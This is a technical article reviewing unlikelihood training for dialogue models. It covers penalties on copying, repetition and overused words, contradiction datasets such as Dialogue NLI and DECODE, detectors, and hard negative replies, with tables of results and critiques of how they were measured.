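A token is penalised only while the model uses it more often than people do. Suppose "I" makes up 6% of the model's words and 4% of people's. The penalty on "I" is then scaled by 0.06 × log 1.5, or about 0.024. For a word that is a hundred times rarer but overused by the same ratio, the scale is about 0.00024. Because these scales are so small, a weight for this penalty cannot be compared directly with a weight for the others. This is presumably also why Li and colleagues tested weights as high as 1,000.

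None of the three rules detects the contradiction that "steak" creates. The word is neither copied nor repeated, and the model might not use it more often than people do. Li and colleagues handle contradictions with labelled negative examples, which the next section covers.

### Results for copying and repetition

The experiments used a transformer with eight encoder and eight decoder layers, pretrained on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on three datasets: ConvAI2, which contains small talk; Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one speaker draws on encyclopedia passages; and ELI5, which contains long answers to questions. The table shows results with greedy decoding for the first two.

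| Data | Training | Copied sequences | Repeats within reply | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | likelihood only | 11.3% | 2.10% | 0.199 |
| ConvAI2 | copying penalty | 3.3% | 0.69% | 0.194 |
| ConvAI2 | repetition penalty | 9.8% | 0.05% | 0.203 |
| ConvAI2 | both | 3.5% | 0.23% | 0.193 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | likelihood only | 44.1% | 1.4% | 0.368 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | copying penalty | 22.9% | 3.7% | 0.346 |
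| Wizard of Wikipedia | repetition penalty | 42.6% | 0.1% | 0.371 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | both | 31.3% | 0.9% | 0.358 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | people | 16.0% | 0.1% | – |

Each penalty reduced the fault it targeted. The repetition penalty seems to have no drawback, since F1 rose slightly on both collections and perplexity on Wizard of Wikipedia stayed at 8.3. The copying penalty raised perplexity on Wizard of Wikipedia to 8.8 and lowered F1 by about two points out of 100. Some copying is appropriate in this task, because the human speaker also quotes the encyclopedia.

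On Wizard of Wikipedia, penalising only copying raised repetition within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%. A model discouraged from copying the encyclopedia passage may reuse phrases from its own reply instead. With beam search, the repetition penalty raised copying from 58.2% to 64.5%. Using both penalties reduced both faults, but reduced copying less than the copying penalty did alone. On ConvAI2, each penalty reduced both faults.

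Repetition was by far the worst on ELI5. In the likelihood model's answers, 61.7% of word sequences were repeats, compared with 1.0% in human answers. The repetition penalty cut this to 5.5%, while perplexity rose only from 21.0 to 21.4 and F1 improved from 0.130 to 0.183. With both penalties, repeats were slightly higher, at 7.8%. In 150 comparisons, human judges picked the model with the repetition penalty as better at answering the question significantly more often than the likelihood model. This is evidence of better replies, but the likelihood model was a very weak baseline because its answers were so repetitive.

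### The price of matching human word use

Li and colleagues tested the vocabulary penalty on ConvAI2 at four weights. They sorted words by how often people use them and divided the list into four groups, which account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of human word use. They also report results for nucleus sampling from the model trained only with likelihood, using cumulative probability thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6.

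| Method | Perplexity | F1 | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | – | – | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| likelihood only | 11.4 | 0.199 | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| penalty weight 1 | 11.4 | 0.200 | 48.3% | 28.9% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| penalty weight 10 | 11.9 | 0.201 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| penalty weight 100 | 12.5 | 0.190 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
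| penalty weight 1,000 | 14.4 | 0.174 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% |
| nucleus sampling, 0.5 | 11.4 | 0.160 | 42.5% | 32.2% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| nucleus sampling, 0.6 | 11.4 | 0.151 | 41.1% | 31.8% | 19.2% | 7.8% |
| unrestricted sampling | 11.4 | 0.141 | 39.4% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 10.1% |

Matching the human rate of common words required a penalty weight of 1,000, which raised perplexity by 26% and lowered F1 by 13%. Li and colleagues write that the match came "at a small cost to perplexity and F1", but the losses were small only at lower weights, which left common words overused. A weight of 10 closed about a third of the gap to the human rate, and a weight of 100 closed two-thirds. Even at 1,000, the model used the rarest words much less often than humans do, because more of the probability taken from frequent words went to words of medium frequency.

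The human evaluation also favoured the lower weights. People held 252 conversations with the models, and judges then chose which of two chatbots they would rather talk to for a long time, with about 200 judgements per pair of models. The models with weights of 10 and 100 beat the likelihood model significantly. The models with weights of 1 and 1,000 showed no detectable difference from it, although the second model's share of frequent words almost exactly matched the human share. Raising the weight past a certain point therefore continued to reduce the overuse of frequent words but no longer detectably improved conversation.

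Sampling matches human word use more closely than any of the penalties and leaves perplexity unchanged, since it does not alter the model. But it lowers F1 more. At a similar share of frequent words, nucleus sampling at 0.5 scores 0.160 and the penalty with a weight of 100 scores 0.190. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage of training, but F1 is a poor measure of reply quality, and they did not ask people to compare the two methods in dialogue.

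### Repetition in models of 2025 and 2026

Chat models now rarely get stuck in repetition loops when writing ordinary prose, but they still do so more often when writing structured text. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested small open models with default settings. Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of outputs when prompted for prose and 21% when prompted for structured output, such as lists of records. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%.

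Compression and greedy decoding make loops more common. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model continue Wikipedia text. Repeated segments made up most of the output in 5.9% of cases with nucleus sampling and 26.6% with greedy decoding. After they removed some of the network's internal components to save memory and fine-tuned the rest, the rates were 12.4% with nucleus sampling and 63.1% with greedy decoding.

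Chen and Wang explain why sampling can fail to end a loop. Each repetition makes the next one more probable. With nucleus sampling set to 0.9, a token that reaches a probability of 0.9 becomes the only candidate. A fixed decoding penalty that subtracts 3 from the token's logit only raises the probability at which this happens to about 0.9945. Chen and Wang propose a penalty that grows exponentially with each recurrence. In 1,800 structured outputs, it ended every loop that would otherwise have run to the length limit. The unlikelihood loss used in training is also strongest at such high probabilities, but Chen and Wang did not test it.

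A stronger penalty during decoding can also harm text that needs repetition. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a penalty of 1.15 reduced loops in several cases and did not affect code. At 1.30, the syntax became increasingly broken in 22 of 30 answers to one programming prompt, and those answers ran to the length limit.

Models can also start repeating themselves late in a long conversation. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested several speech models, reporting single runs in which Qwen2.5-Omni started repeating one response after about 11 turns, while LLaMA-Omni2 remained stable for 60. Models can also repeat themselves without reusing the same words. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) examined emotional-support conversations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which were already old models by then.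 If they used a supportive tactic in one turn, they were about twice as likely as people to use it again in the next. Measures of word overlap did not detect this, and a penalty on repeated word sequences would not catch it either. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem in reasoning models, which can repeat the same argument in new words.

Language models still overuse some words and phrases. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found "testament to" 222 times per million words in text from several companies' models, compared with 7 times in human text. Rewards used in training can cause overuse, as well as imitation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned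 such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin", and the overuse spread to responses without that personality.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5, which had started training before the discovery, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt. A vocabulary penalty could also have reduced how often the model said "goblin", but the reward would have kept increasing it.

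### Where the loss is still in use

The unlikelihood loss is still used, mainly as one part of larger training methods. He, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, apply it to Qwen3 models that solve competition mathematics. Their main method trains a model to match a copy of itself that can see the reference solution, but the trained model sometimes repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. A program therefore looks for a passage that occurs three times in the model's output, and the unlikelihood loss penalises up to 256 tokens of the third occurrence, with all the preceding text as context.

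With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 7.55% to 2.92%. Accuracy rose only from 23.0% to 23.7%, which could easily be noise. A second loss, which trains the model when to stop, raised accuracy more. With both losses, accuracy reached 27.8% and 4.77% of answers hit the limit. Using negative examples from a model that had already gone through the main training lowered that share to 3.50%, so examples of the faults that this training produces seem to work better than examples from the original model.

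Li and colleagues tried powers of ten for the penalty weight. He and colleagues instead measure how strongly each loss pushes on the model's trainable parameters at the start of training and choose the weight that makes the two pushes equal. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also uses the unlikelihood loss and argues that its weight has to be small.

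Other researchers have applied the penalty in reinforcement learning. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) trains models to answer medical questions briefly and subtracts from the reward when an answer repeats word sequences. Without this deduction, Llama-3.1-8B's answers filled with repeated text and its accuracy fell to 13%, compared with 56% when the deduction was used. Qwen models trained the same way did not need the deduction.

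The main objection to the unlikelihood loss is that it gives the model no guidance on what to write instead. Lee and colleagues write that, for this reason, methods of this kind often worsen perplexity even though they reduce repetition. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) reports that models trained with the loss switched to rare words, which lowered measured repetition but made the text disjointed. Bans on overused words can have a similar effect. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), banning the name "Elara" made "Hemlock" more common.

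Paech and colleagues trained Gemma to avoid its overused phrases with a loss that specifies the replacements. Each training example contains one rejected token, such as "Elara", and several alternatives to which the model already assigned a reasonable probability at that point, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". The loss raises the alternatives above the rejected token and switches off once they lead by a set margin. In the vegetarian example, a developer could list "tofu" and "soup" as alternatives to "steak", and the logit of "gravel" would hardly change.

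## Unlikelihood training against contradictions

Li and colleagues penalised contradictions, such as mentioning "steak" after "I am a vegetarian", using labelled examples from the Dialogue NLI dataset. Welleck, Weston and colleagues introduced this dataset in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018). After training with the penalty, Li and colleagues' model assigned much lower probabilities to contradictory replies. They did not test whether it also contradicted itself less in conversation.

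### From sentences to labels

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labeling a pair of sentences as an entailment if the first implies the second, a contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. Dialogue NLI applies these labels to pairs of sentences from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers who played assigned characters. A few persona sentences, such as "I have a pet dog", describe each character.

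Crowdworkers reduced each of the 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. A program then inferred the labels by comparing triples. Take these two sentences:

- "i really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" becomes (i, dislike, cooking).
- "i like to cook with food i grow in my garden" becomes (i, like_activity, cooking).

The program labels the pair a contradiction because both have the same subject and object, and its list of opposite relations includes "dislike" and "like_activity". The other rules work similarly.

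| Label | How the triples compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | identical | a remark about chess tournaments, and "i like to play chess" |
| neutral | unrelated relations | "i have pets", and a remark about an old car |
| contradiction | opposite relations, same object | the two sentences about cooking |
| contradiction | same relation, incompatible objects | "i am 7 foot tall", and a remark about being short |
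| contradiction | a different number | "i have a brother and 3 sisters", and the same sentence with "four" |

The program also labels a pair neutral if one sentence, such as a greeting, has no triple, or if both facts appear in the same character's description.

Utterances from the conversations were assigned triples automatically. If a speaker's character has a pet dog, any utterance by that speaker containing the word "dog" gets the triple (i, have_pet, dog). The question "do you have a dog?" would therefore count as a statement about the speaker's own pet.

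Welleck and colleagues define contradiction broadly, as a pair of statements that the same character is unlikely to make. "I'm a lawyer" contradicts "I'm a doctor", and the rules also treat two different former jobs as a contradiction. To check the labels, they asked three people to judge each of the 16,500 test pairs. At least two of the three agreed with the program's label on 75% of all pairs and 71% of the contradictions. The training pairs were not checked this way. If their labels are about as accurate, more than a quarter of the negative examples are replies that most people would not clearly call contradictions.

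The rules list "vegetarian" and "carnivore" as incompatible, so "i am a carnivore" would be a negative example after "i am a vegetarian". But no rule connects being a vegetarian with eating steak, so a model trained on these labels would have to generalise to avoid "steak".

### From labels to replies

Li and colleagues first trained the model on sentence pairs, using the first sentence as the context and the second as the reply. Entailing and neutral replies together provided about 310,000 positive examples, and contradictions provided about 110,000 negative ones. The model trained on the positives with the likelihood loss and on the negatives with the unlikelihood loss, which penalised every token of the contradictory reply.

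The entailing replies are of two kinds. Some had appeared in the same conversation as the first sentence, so they tend to sound natural. The others, called triple-entailing, share only the first sentence's triple and can be awkward as replies.

In the second experiment, the context was a full character description and the conversation so far. The program searched this context for a sentence with the same triple as the first sentence of a labelled pair, and used the second sentence of the pair as the reply. For example, if a character dislikes cooking, the sentence about cooking with home-grown food could become a negative example in that character's conversation.

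The main measure was selection accuracy, the share of cases in which the model gave a good reply lower perplexity than a contradictory reply to the same context. Random guessing would score 50%. In the table, "before" is a model trained by likelihood on Reddit and then on ConvAI2, which uses the Persona-Chat conversations. "After" is the model trained with the NLI examples as well.

| Task | Reply | Chosen over contradiction, before | After | Perplexity, before | After |
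|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence pairs | entailing | 72% | 96% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| sentence pairs | triple-entailing | 41% | 85% | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| sentence pairs | neutral | 18% | 78% | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| sentence pairs | contradiction | – | – | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| full dialogues | triple-entailing | 66.5% | 89.0% | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| full dialogues | neutral | 36.8% | 69.8% | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| full dialogues | contradiction | – | – | 35.9 | 63.5 |

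The improvement on sentence pairs was very large. A perplexity of 12.5 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.08 per token, and 248.9 to about 0.004. The effect in full dialogues was much smaller, and the model still preferred the contradiction to a neutral reply 30% of the time. The contradicted sentence is only one of many in a full dialogue, which probably makes the conflict harder to detect. Perplexity on ordinary ConvAI2 conversation rose only slightly in both experiments, from 11.4 to 11.9 and 11.8.

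In one example from Li and colleagues, a speaker enjoys watching sports. The speaker adds "I do not like running though" in one version and "I do like running though" in the other.

| Speaker's view of running | Reply | Status | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not like it | "I love running." | contradiction | 25.5 | 226.9 |
| does not like it | "I despise running." | good | 29.9 | 9.4 |
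| likes it | "I love running." | good | 26.2 | 3.1 |
| likes it | "I despise running." | contradiction | 42.8 | 247.1 |

Before the training, "I love running" was about equally probable in the versions with and without the word "not". Afterwards, its perplexity was 3.1 in one version and 226.9 in the other.

This example also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the model learned to avoid certain wordings in every context. Doing so could raise its selection accuracy somewhat, because the second sentence in Dialogue NLI gives some clues to the label on its own. Welleck and colleagues trained a classifier on only the second sentence, and it was right 57% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label. But avoiding certain wordings in every context would not make the same sentence much more probable in one context and much less probable in another.

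### Why contradictions seemed probable

On sentence pairs, the likelihood-trained model assigned higher probability to contradictions than to neutral or triple-entailing replies. Li and colleagues think this is because contradictions share many words with the first sentence. People tend to stay on topic and reuse its words, and a model trained to imitate them learns to do the same. For example, a sentence containing "running" is a good guess after "I do not like running", whether or not the two sentences contradict each other.

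Another of their examples supports this. The speaker mentions working in real estate for 12 years. A near-copy of the sentence with "fifteen" in place of "12" had a perplexity of 3.1, while a correct paraphrase had 3.9, so the contradiction was more probable.

The example about running is less clear. The model may have preferred "love" because it appears in both versions of the context while "despise" appears in neither, or because "love" is the more common word in general. The model was somewhat sensitive to meaning, since "I despise running" became more probable when the speaker disliked running.

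The 18% figure for neutral replies needs careful interpretation because a model that simply prefers relevant replies would do badly on this test. The rules for neutral pairs favour sentences about unrelated facts, whereas most contradictions concern the same subject as the context. For example, if someone says they like running, the contradiction "I hate running" is on topic, but the neutral reply "I have a dog" is not. Triple-entailing replies are a fairer comparison because they state the same fact as the context. On those, the model scored 41%, only somewhat worse than guessing. Shared words are a plausible cause of that result, but Li and colleagues did not compare contradictions with good replies that had the same amount of overlap.

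### The cost to good replies

In the sentence-pair experiment, unlikelihood training made both contradictions and good replies less probable. The perplexity of triple-entailing replies rose from 17.5 to 26.6, even though the model had trained on such replies as positive examples. Good replies became more probable relative to contradictions only because the probability of contradictions fell far more.

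The shared words probably explain part of this as well. If the context is "i have a brother and 3 sisters" and the negative example is the same sentence with "four" in place of "3", only "four" is wrong, but the loss penalises every word. If the model gives "four" a probability of 0.1 and the following "sisters" 0.9, the loss pushes "sisters" down nine times as hard as "four".

Good and bad replies can also begin with the same words. Suppose a word with probability p begins one good reply and one bad reply to the same context, and the penalty weight is α. The combined loss for that word is

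−log p − α log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + α). With a weight of 1, the model should give the word a probability of 0.5, although both replies begin with it. More positive examples would raise this figure, but the penalty would still hold the word back.

In full dialogues, by contrast, good replies became more probable. The penalty also had much less effect on the contradictions there, so the positive examples may have outweighed it.

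Li and colleagues trained neither of their likelihood-trained models on the positive NLI examples, so some of the improvement could come from training on several hundred thousand extra replies, especially in full dialogues, where the good replies gained probability. The penalty is the more likely cause of the jump from 12.5 to 248.9, since training only on good replies that share words with the contradictions should not make the contradictions so improbable.

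### Scoring a reply and generating one

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) raise a more serious objection in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, which introduced DECODE, a dataset of human-written contradictions. They call the contradiction experiments preliminary because Li and colleagues reported perplexity but "did not measure actual generations or contradiction rates".

In the vegetarian example, the unlikelihood step in the previous section lowered the probability of "steak" from 0.40 to 0.28 and raised that of "tofu" from 0.30 to 0.38. Selection accuracy on this pair goes from 0% to 100% because "tofu" is now more likely than "steak". Greedy decoding would no longer produce "steak", but sampling would still produce it 28% of the time.

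A test with two ready-made replies also leaves out everything else the model might say. Training may make "I love running" improbable for someone who dislikes running but leave "I go jogging every morning" as probable as before. The contradiction rate in conversation depends on the total probability of all contradictory replies, which perplexity on a fixed list doesn't measure, even when it changes a lot.

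Li and colleagues released 13 trained models, nine with penalties on copying and repetition and four with the vocabulary penalty. None was trained against contradictions, so other researchers could not simply talk to such a model and count its mistakes.

Nie and colleagues also object that Dialogue NLI covers only Persona-Chat and relies on partly automatic labels. They trained the same kind of contradiction detector on different datasets and tested each one on chats between people and bots, half of which ended in a contradiction. The detector was right 75% of the time after training on Dialogue NLI and 85% after training on DECODE. The triple rules thus capture much of what people recognise as contradiction but also miss a good deal.

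### Tests on generated replies

The missing comparison appears in a later study by Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*. They fine-tuned Blender, a three-billion-parameter chatbot, on the same examples with penalty weights of 0, 1 and 10, where 0 means likelihood training on the good replies alone.

The examples were built from an NLI dataset that includes telephone conversations. In one example, the model has just said "Yeah I'm in North Carolina", and the other speaker asks "Are you in South Carolina?" The good reply is "No, I'm in North Carolina", and the negative example is "Yes, I'm in South Carolina." The training and validation data contained 8,000 such examples. In the test, the model generated ten candidate answers to each question with beam search, and a classifier labeled each answer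 as meaning yes or no.

Sato and colleagues report the share of lists that contain at least one consistent answer and the share of answers in those lists that are consistent. Multiplying the two gives the share of all answers that are consistent.

| Model | Consistent answers, "yes" correct | Consistent answers, "no" correct | Lists with no consistent answer, "yes" correct | Lists with no consistent answer, "no" correct |
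|---|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 71% | 57% | 14% | 23% |
| penalty weight 0 | 41% | 76% | 0% | 0.4% |
| penalty weight 1 | 87% | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| penalty weight 10 | 88% | 91% | 9% | 6% |

Without the penalty, fine-tuning mostly taught the model to say "no". The model said "no" in 59% of its answers when "yes" was correct and in 76% when "no" was correct. With a penalty weight of 1, those figures became 13% and 84%. The good examples were the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from the penalty. This is the best evidence here that unlikelihood training can reduce contradictions in text that a model generates.

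The penalty also made the ten answers in each list more alike. With a penalty weight of 0, nearly every list contained at least one consistent answer, but with a weight of 1, up to a tenth of the lists contained none. The penalised model is right more often, but when it is wrong, a filter may have no better answer in the list to choose.

The test, however, is narrow. The training and test questions follow the same yes-or-no pattern, and each asks about something the model said one turn earlier. In a check, the classifier agreed with human labels on 92% of the answers it could classify, but it tended to miss answers that contradicted themselves, such as a "No" followed by a statement that meant yes. Sato and colleagues dropped questions with ambiguous answers and did not measure whether the fine-tuned models could still hold an ordinary conversation.

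Song, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *BoB*, used human raters to test the unlikelihood loss on a different model. Their chatbot has one component that writes a draft reply and another that revises it to fit the character. They trained the second component on general NLI data, with the unlikelihood loss on contradictions, and compared the chatbot with a version without this loss. Five people rated 100 replies from each version, giving 1 for a reply that fitted the character, 0 for an irrelevant one and −1 for a contradiction.

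| Version | Perplexity gap between contradictions and entailing replies | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| with unlikelihood loss | 76.1 | 0.60 |
| without it | 7.8 | 0.48 |

The penalty made the perplexity gap almost ten times as large but raised the human rating by only 0.12. With 100 replies, some of that increase could be chance. The rating can also rise when a chatbot mentions its character more often, even if it contradicts itself just as much. Song and colleagues do not say whether the version without the penalty still trained on the entailing NLI sentences, so the extra data may account for part of the difference. Similarly, in a Chinese version tested on dialogues chosen to involve the speaker's character, the perplexity gap rose from 4.1 to 85.4, but the human rating rose only from 0.09 to 0.15.

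Welleck and colleagues had found a similar mismatch when they used Dialogue NLI for re-ranking. Their chatbot chose from ready-made replies, and a detector lowered the score of any reply that seemed to contradict the character. On a test set about possessions and family, contradictions fell from 32.5% of the chatbot's top choices to 9.0%. People then held about 100 conversations with each version and marked the contradictions. Adjusted for how strict each person was, the estimated rate was 25% without re-ranking and 16% with it, but the margins of error overlapped.

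## Bad replies written by people or synthesised to be hard to spot

A program labelled the contradictions in Dialogue NLI and could find only the kinds that its rules describe. People can contradict anything said earlier in a conversation, and Nie and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write such contradictions for DECODE. Other researchers have collected replies that share words with the conversation but make no sense in it. Nearly all of these researchers wanted negative examples for classifiers, which judge replies. It is less clear that the examples suit generators, which write replies.

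### Writing contradictions for DECODE

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw part of an existing dialogue and added one or two utterances so that the last one contradicted something the same speaker had said. They also marked every earlier utterance involved in the contradiction. The dialogues came from ConvAI2, Wizard of Wikipedia, EmpatheticDialogues (conversations about emotional situations) and Blended Skill Talk, which mixes the styles of the other three.

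In one example, a speaker learns that the other person was served Brussels sprouts and liver and says "Oh, disgusting". The added ending is "Brussel sprouts and liver sounds delicious to me!"

Before contributing, each worker had to classify five dialogues correctly, three of which ended in a contradiction. No worker could write more than 20 examples, which limited the influence of any one person's habits. Three other people then checked about 6,300 of the contradictions. All three agreed with the writer in 65% of cases, two agreed in 19%, and one or none in 16%. Nie and colleagues used the 4,121 contradictions with full agreement for validation and testing. The other 13,592 of the 17,713 contradictions went into the training set without this guarantee. If they resemble the checked sample, most checkers would disagree with the writer on about one in six of them. The corresponding figure for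 Dialogue NLI was more than one in four.

To balance the data, Nie and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary dialogues of similar length from the same collections. The acceptable endings therefore come from people who were just chatting, while people paid to contradict themselves wrote the contradictory ones. A classifier might learn to recognise the style of the contradictory endings without comparing them with anything said before. Researchers call such an accidental clue an annotation artefact.

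### Two edits that expose shortcuts

Nie and colleagues used the marked evidence to test for artefacts by editing the dialogues. One edit deletes the contradicted utterances, each with a neighbouring one so that the speakers still alternate. Once "Oh, disgusting" is deleted, the speaker can call sprouts and liver delicious without contradiction. The original and edited dialogues form a counterfactual pair because they end with the same utterance, which is a contradiction only in the original. Similarly, "For dinner I had steak" is a negative example after "I am a vegetarian" but an acceptable reply once that sentence is removed.

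The other edit inserts two unrelated utterances before the ending, which should leave the label unchanged. In one example, a speaker says that an ash stain on someone's work trousers "sucks really bad" and later says it is no big deal. The edit inserts a randomly chosen exchange about remembering good times between these two remarks, which still conflict.

Nie and colleagues used these edits only for testing. In training, the deletion would be more useful than the other edit, because a model that just avoided the wording of the final utterance would do well on the negative example but badly on the positive example that ends with the same utterance.

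### What the detectors learned

Nie and colleagues compared two ways of building a contradiction detector from RoBERTa, a pretrained network for classifying text. One joins all the earlier utterances into a single text and reads it together with the last utterance. The other pairs the last utterance uₙ with each earlier utterance uᵢ by the same speaker, scores every pair separately and keeps the highest score:

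p(contradiction) = maxᵢ f(uᵢ, uₙ)

The table shows accuracy on DECODE's test set and on 764 chats between people and bots. Both sets are balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector reads | Training data | DECODE test | Chats with bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole dialogue | Dialogue NLI | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| whole dialogue | DECODE | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| whole dialogue | DECODE and four NLI datasets | 97.5% | 77.1% |
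| pairs of utterances | Dialogue NLI | 76.5% | 75.3% |
| pairs of utterances | four NLI datasets without DECODE | 86.7% | 77.4% |
| pairs of utterances | DECODE | 93.2% | 84.7% |
| pairs of utterances | DECODE and four NLI datasets | 94.2% | 83.6% |

The whole-dialogue detector did better on DECODE's own test set but much worse on the chats with bots, because it had largely learned what a deliberate contradiction sounds like. When Nie and colleagues removed the contradicted turns, its accuracy was only 34.4%, as it still labelled about two-thirds of the harmless endings contradictions. The detector that reads pairs had an accuracy of 78.4%, but its input leaves out the other speaker's words, so it cannot resolve a pronoun that refers to something the other person mentioned.

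Balanced test sets also make detectors look more useful than they are. Across the complete chats, the bots contradicted themselves in 381 of 8,933 utterances, even though some workers had been told to provoke contradictions. The best detector found 74% of these, but only 24% of the utterances it flagged were contradictions. A developer who used every flagged utterance as a negative example would mostly penalise good replies.

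The detector is more reliable for comparing chatbots. It flagged 74.3% of the bot utterances that all three annotators had called contradictions, and 5.5% of the human utterances. Across bots, its average score correlated at 0.81 with the contradiction rate people reported. Some of the bots were trained with the unlikelihood loss, but Nie and colleagues do not discuss how often those contradicted themselves.

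### Choosing replies with the detector

Nie and colleagues then used the best detector to re-rank candidate replies from a 2.7-billion-parameter version of Blender. They tried beam search with ten candidates and top-k sampling with 40. The contradiction rates in the table are high because half the test contexts came from places where the bot had contradicted itself.

| Decoding | Re-ranked | Contradictions, by the detector | Contradictions, by people |
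|---|---|---|---|
| beam search | no | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| beam search | yes | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| top-k sampling | no | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| top-k sampling | yes | 1.1% | 25.6% |

When candidates were sampled, the detector nearly always accepted at least one, and its count of contradictions fell almost to zero. People still found four-fifths as many as before. Nie and colleagues had expected the detector's figure to be too low, because the same detector chose the replies and graded them. Beam search improved less on the detector's measure because its ten candidates were often rewordings of the same reply.

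The true improvement was about six percentage points with either method, a real gain for a method that leaves the chatbot unchanged. However, anyone relying only on the detector would have thought the problem was solved.

### How models contradict themselves

The detector missed so much partly because chatbots and people contradict themselves differently. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, collected 10,503 contradictory replies and 17,271 consistent ones from eight chatbots, including ChatGPT. They looked for contexts that end in a follow-up question, such as "Do you do ballet practice often?" to someone who has just hurt a toe doing ballet. One chatbot replied, "I have never done ballet". To find these contexts, they checked whether a language model gave the question a much lower probability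 when the earlier statement was removed.

One detector was trained on human-written contradictions from DECODE and another on the same number of model-written ones. The second was always tested on a chatbot whose replies it had not seen in training.

| Detector's training data | Human-written test | Model-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| DECODE | 95.2% | 54.0–65.5% |
| replies from other chatbots | 84.2% | 69.0–80.0% |

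On some chatbots, the DECODE detector was barely better than guessing. Training on the model-written data worked better partly because its training and test contexts came from the same collection. But the advantage also held on dialogues from two other collections and, by a smaller margin, on the chats with bots that Nie and colleagues had gathered.

Chatbots sometimes contradict themselves within a single reply. One said of a place it was about to visit, "I've been to this place before", then said it had never been to the country. For seven of the eight chatbots, at least 4 of 50 sampled contradictions were of this kind, while Sato and colleagues found none among 200 human-written contradictions. Chatbots also claim the other speaker's experiences. One mentioned snow at the weekend, then said it had enjoyed the rain, though it was the other speaker who had had rain. CDConv, a Chinese dataset,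 labels these two faults separately, according to *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026).

Model-written contradictions are also often vague. When at least one annotator saw a contradiction in a reply, the other two agreed 78.4% of the time if a human had written it and 30.4% of the time if a chatbot had. People paid to write a contradiction make it plain, but when a chatbot's reply describes being called back "to set up an interview" after an interview, it is unclear whether this refers to a second one.

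More recent models also struggle with this collection. *VISTA* (2025) uses several language models to check the claims in a dialogue turn by turn. Giving the models the dialogue as well as a list of earlier claims raised the F1 score for detecting contradictions by 9.3 points with GPT-4o and 61.2 points with GPT-5. Most of the gain came from contradictions the models had previously missed.

### Irrelevant replies that borrow words

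The simplest way to get an irrelevant reply is to take one at random from another conversation. Such replies rarely mention anything in the context, so a classifier can reject them by counting shared words. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, therefore asked people to write hard negatives for DailyDialog++, an extension of DailyDialog.

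The writers used words from the context, or related words, in a reply that did not fit. In one dialogue, a speaker boasts that 30 push-ups a minute are a piece of cake. The bad replies include "Push up the window and look out for a minute" and an offer of a piece of cake before the gym. Two other people then checked each reply and removed or rewrote any that might be acceptable, and another person made a final check. The dataset has five such replies for each of 11,429 contexts, and five good replies for each of 19,071 contexts.

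Sai and colleagues trained DEB, a classifier based on the pretrained network BERT, first on 727 million Reddit exchanges. After further training with random negatives, it distinguished good replies from random ones with 88% accuracy, but from hard negatives with only 67%. Training on both kinds raised accuracy on hard negatives to 93% and left accuracy on random ones about the same. A simpler classifier trained only on hard negatives improved from 60% to 88% on them but fell from 75% to 60% on random ones, possibly because it learned to treat words shared with the conversation as a sign of a bad reply.

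Some of the improvement may come from artefacts. The hard negatives average 13.8 words and the good replies 10.1, so a classifier could partly tell them apart by length alone. Adding hard negatives for only 100 contexts to DEB's training data raised the share of hard negatives it caught from 46% to 71%. A few examples may have been enough to teach it to look beyond shared words, or the writers' style may be easy to recognise. Sai and colleagues don't report testing a classifier that sees only the reply, which would help to separate these two explanations.

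### Hard negatives without human writers

*Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) lists seven kinds of error found in bad replies that stay on topic: wrong people or things, wrong times, contradictory or extra details, words that belong to the other speaker, failure to address the last remark, an unsuitable tone or purpose, and poor language. It then describes two generators, built from GPT-2, that produce such errors automatically.

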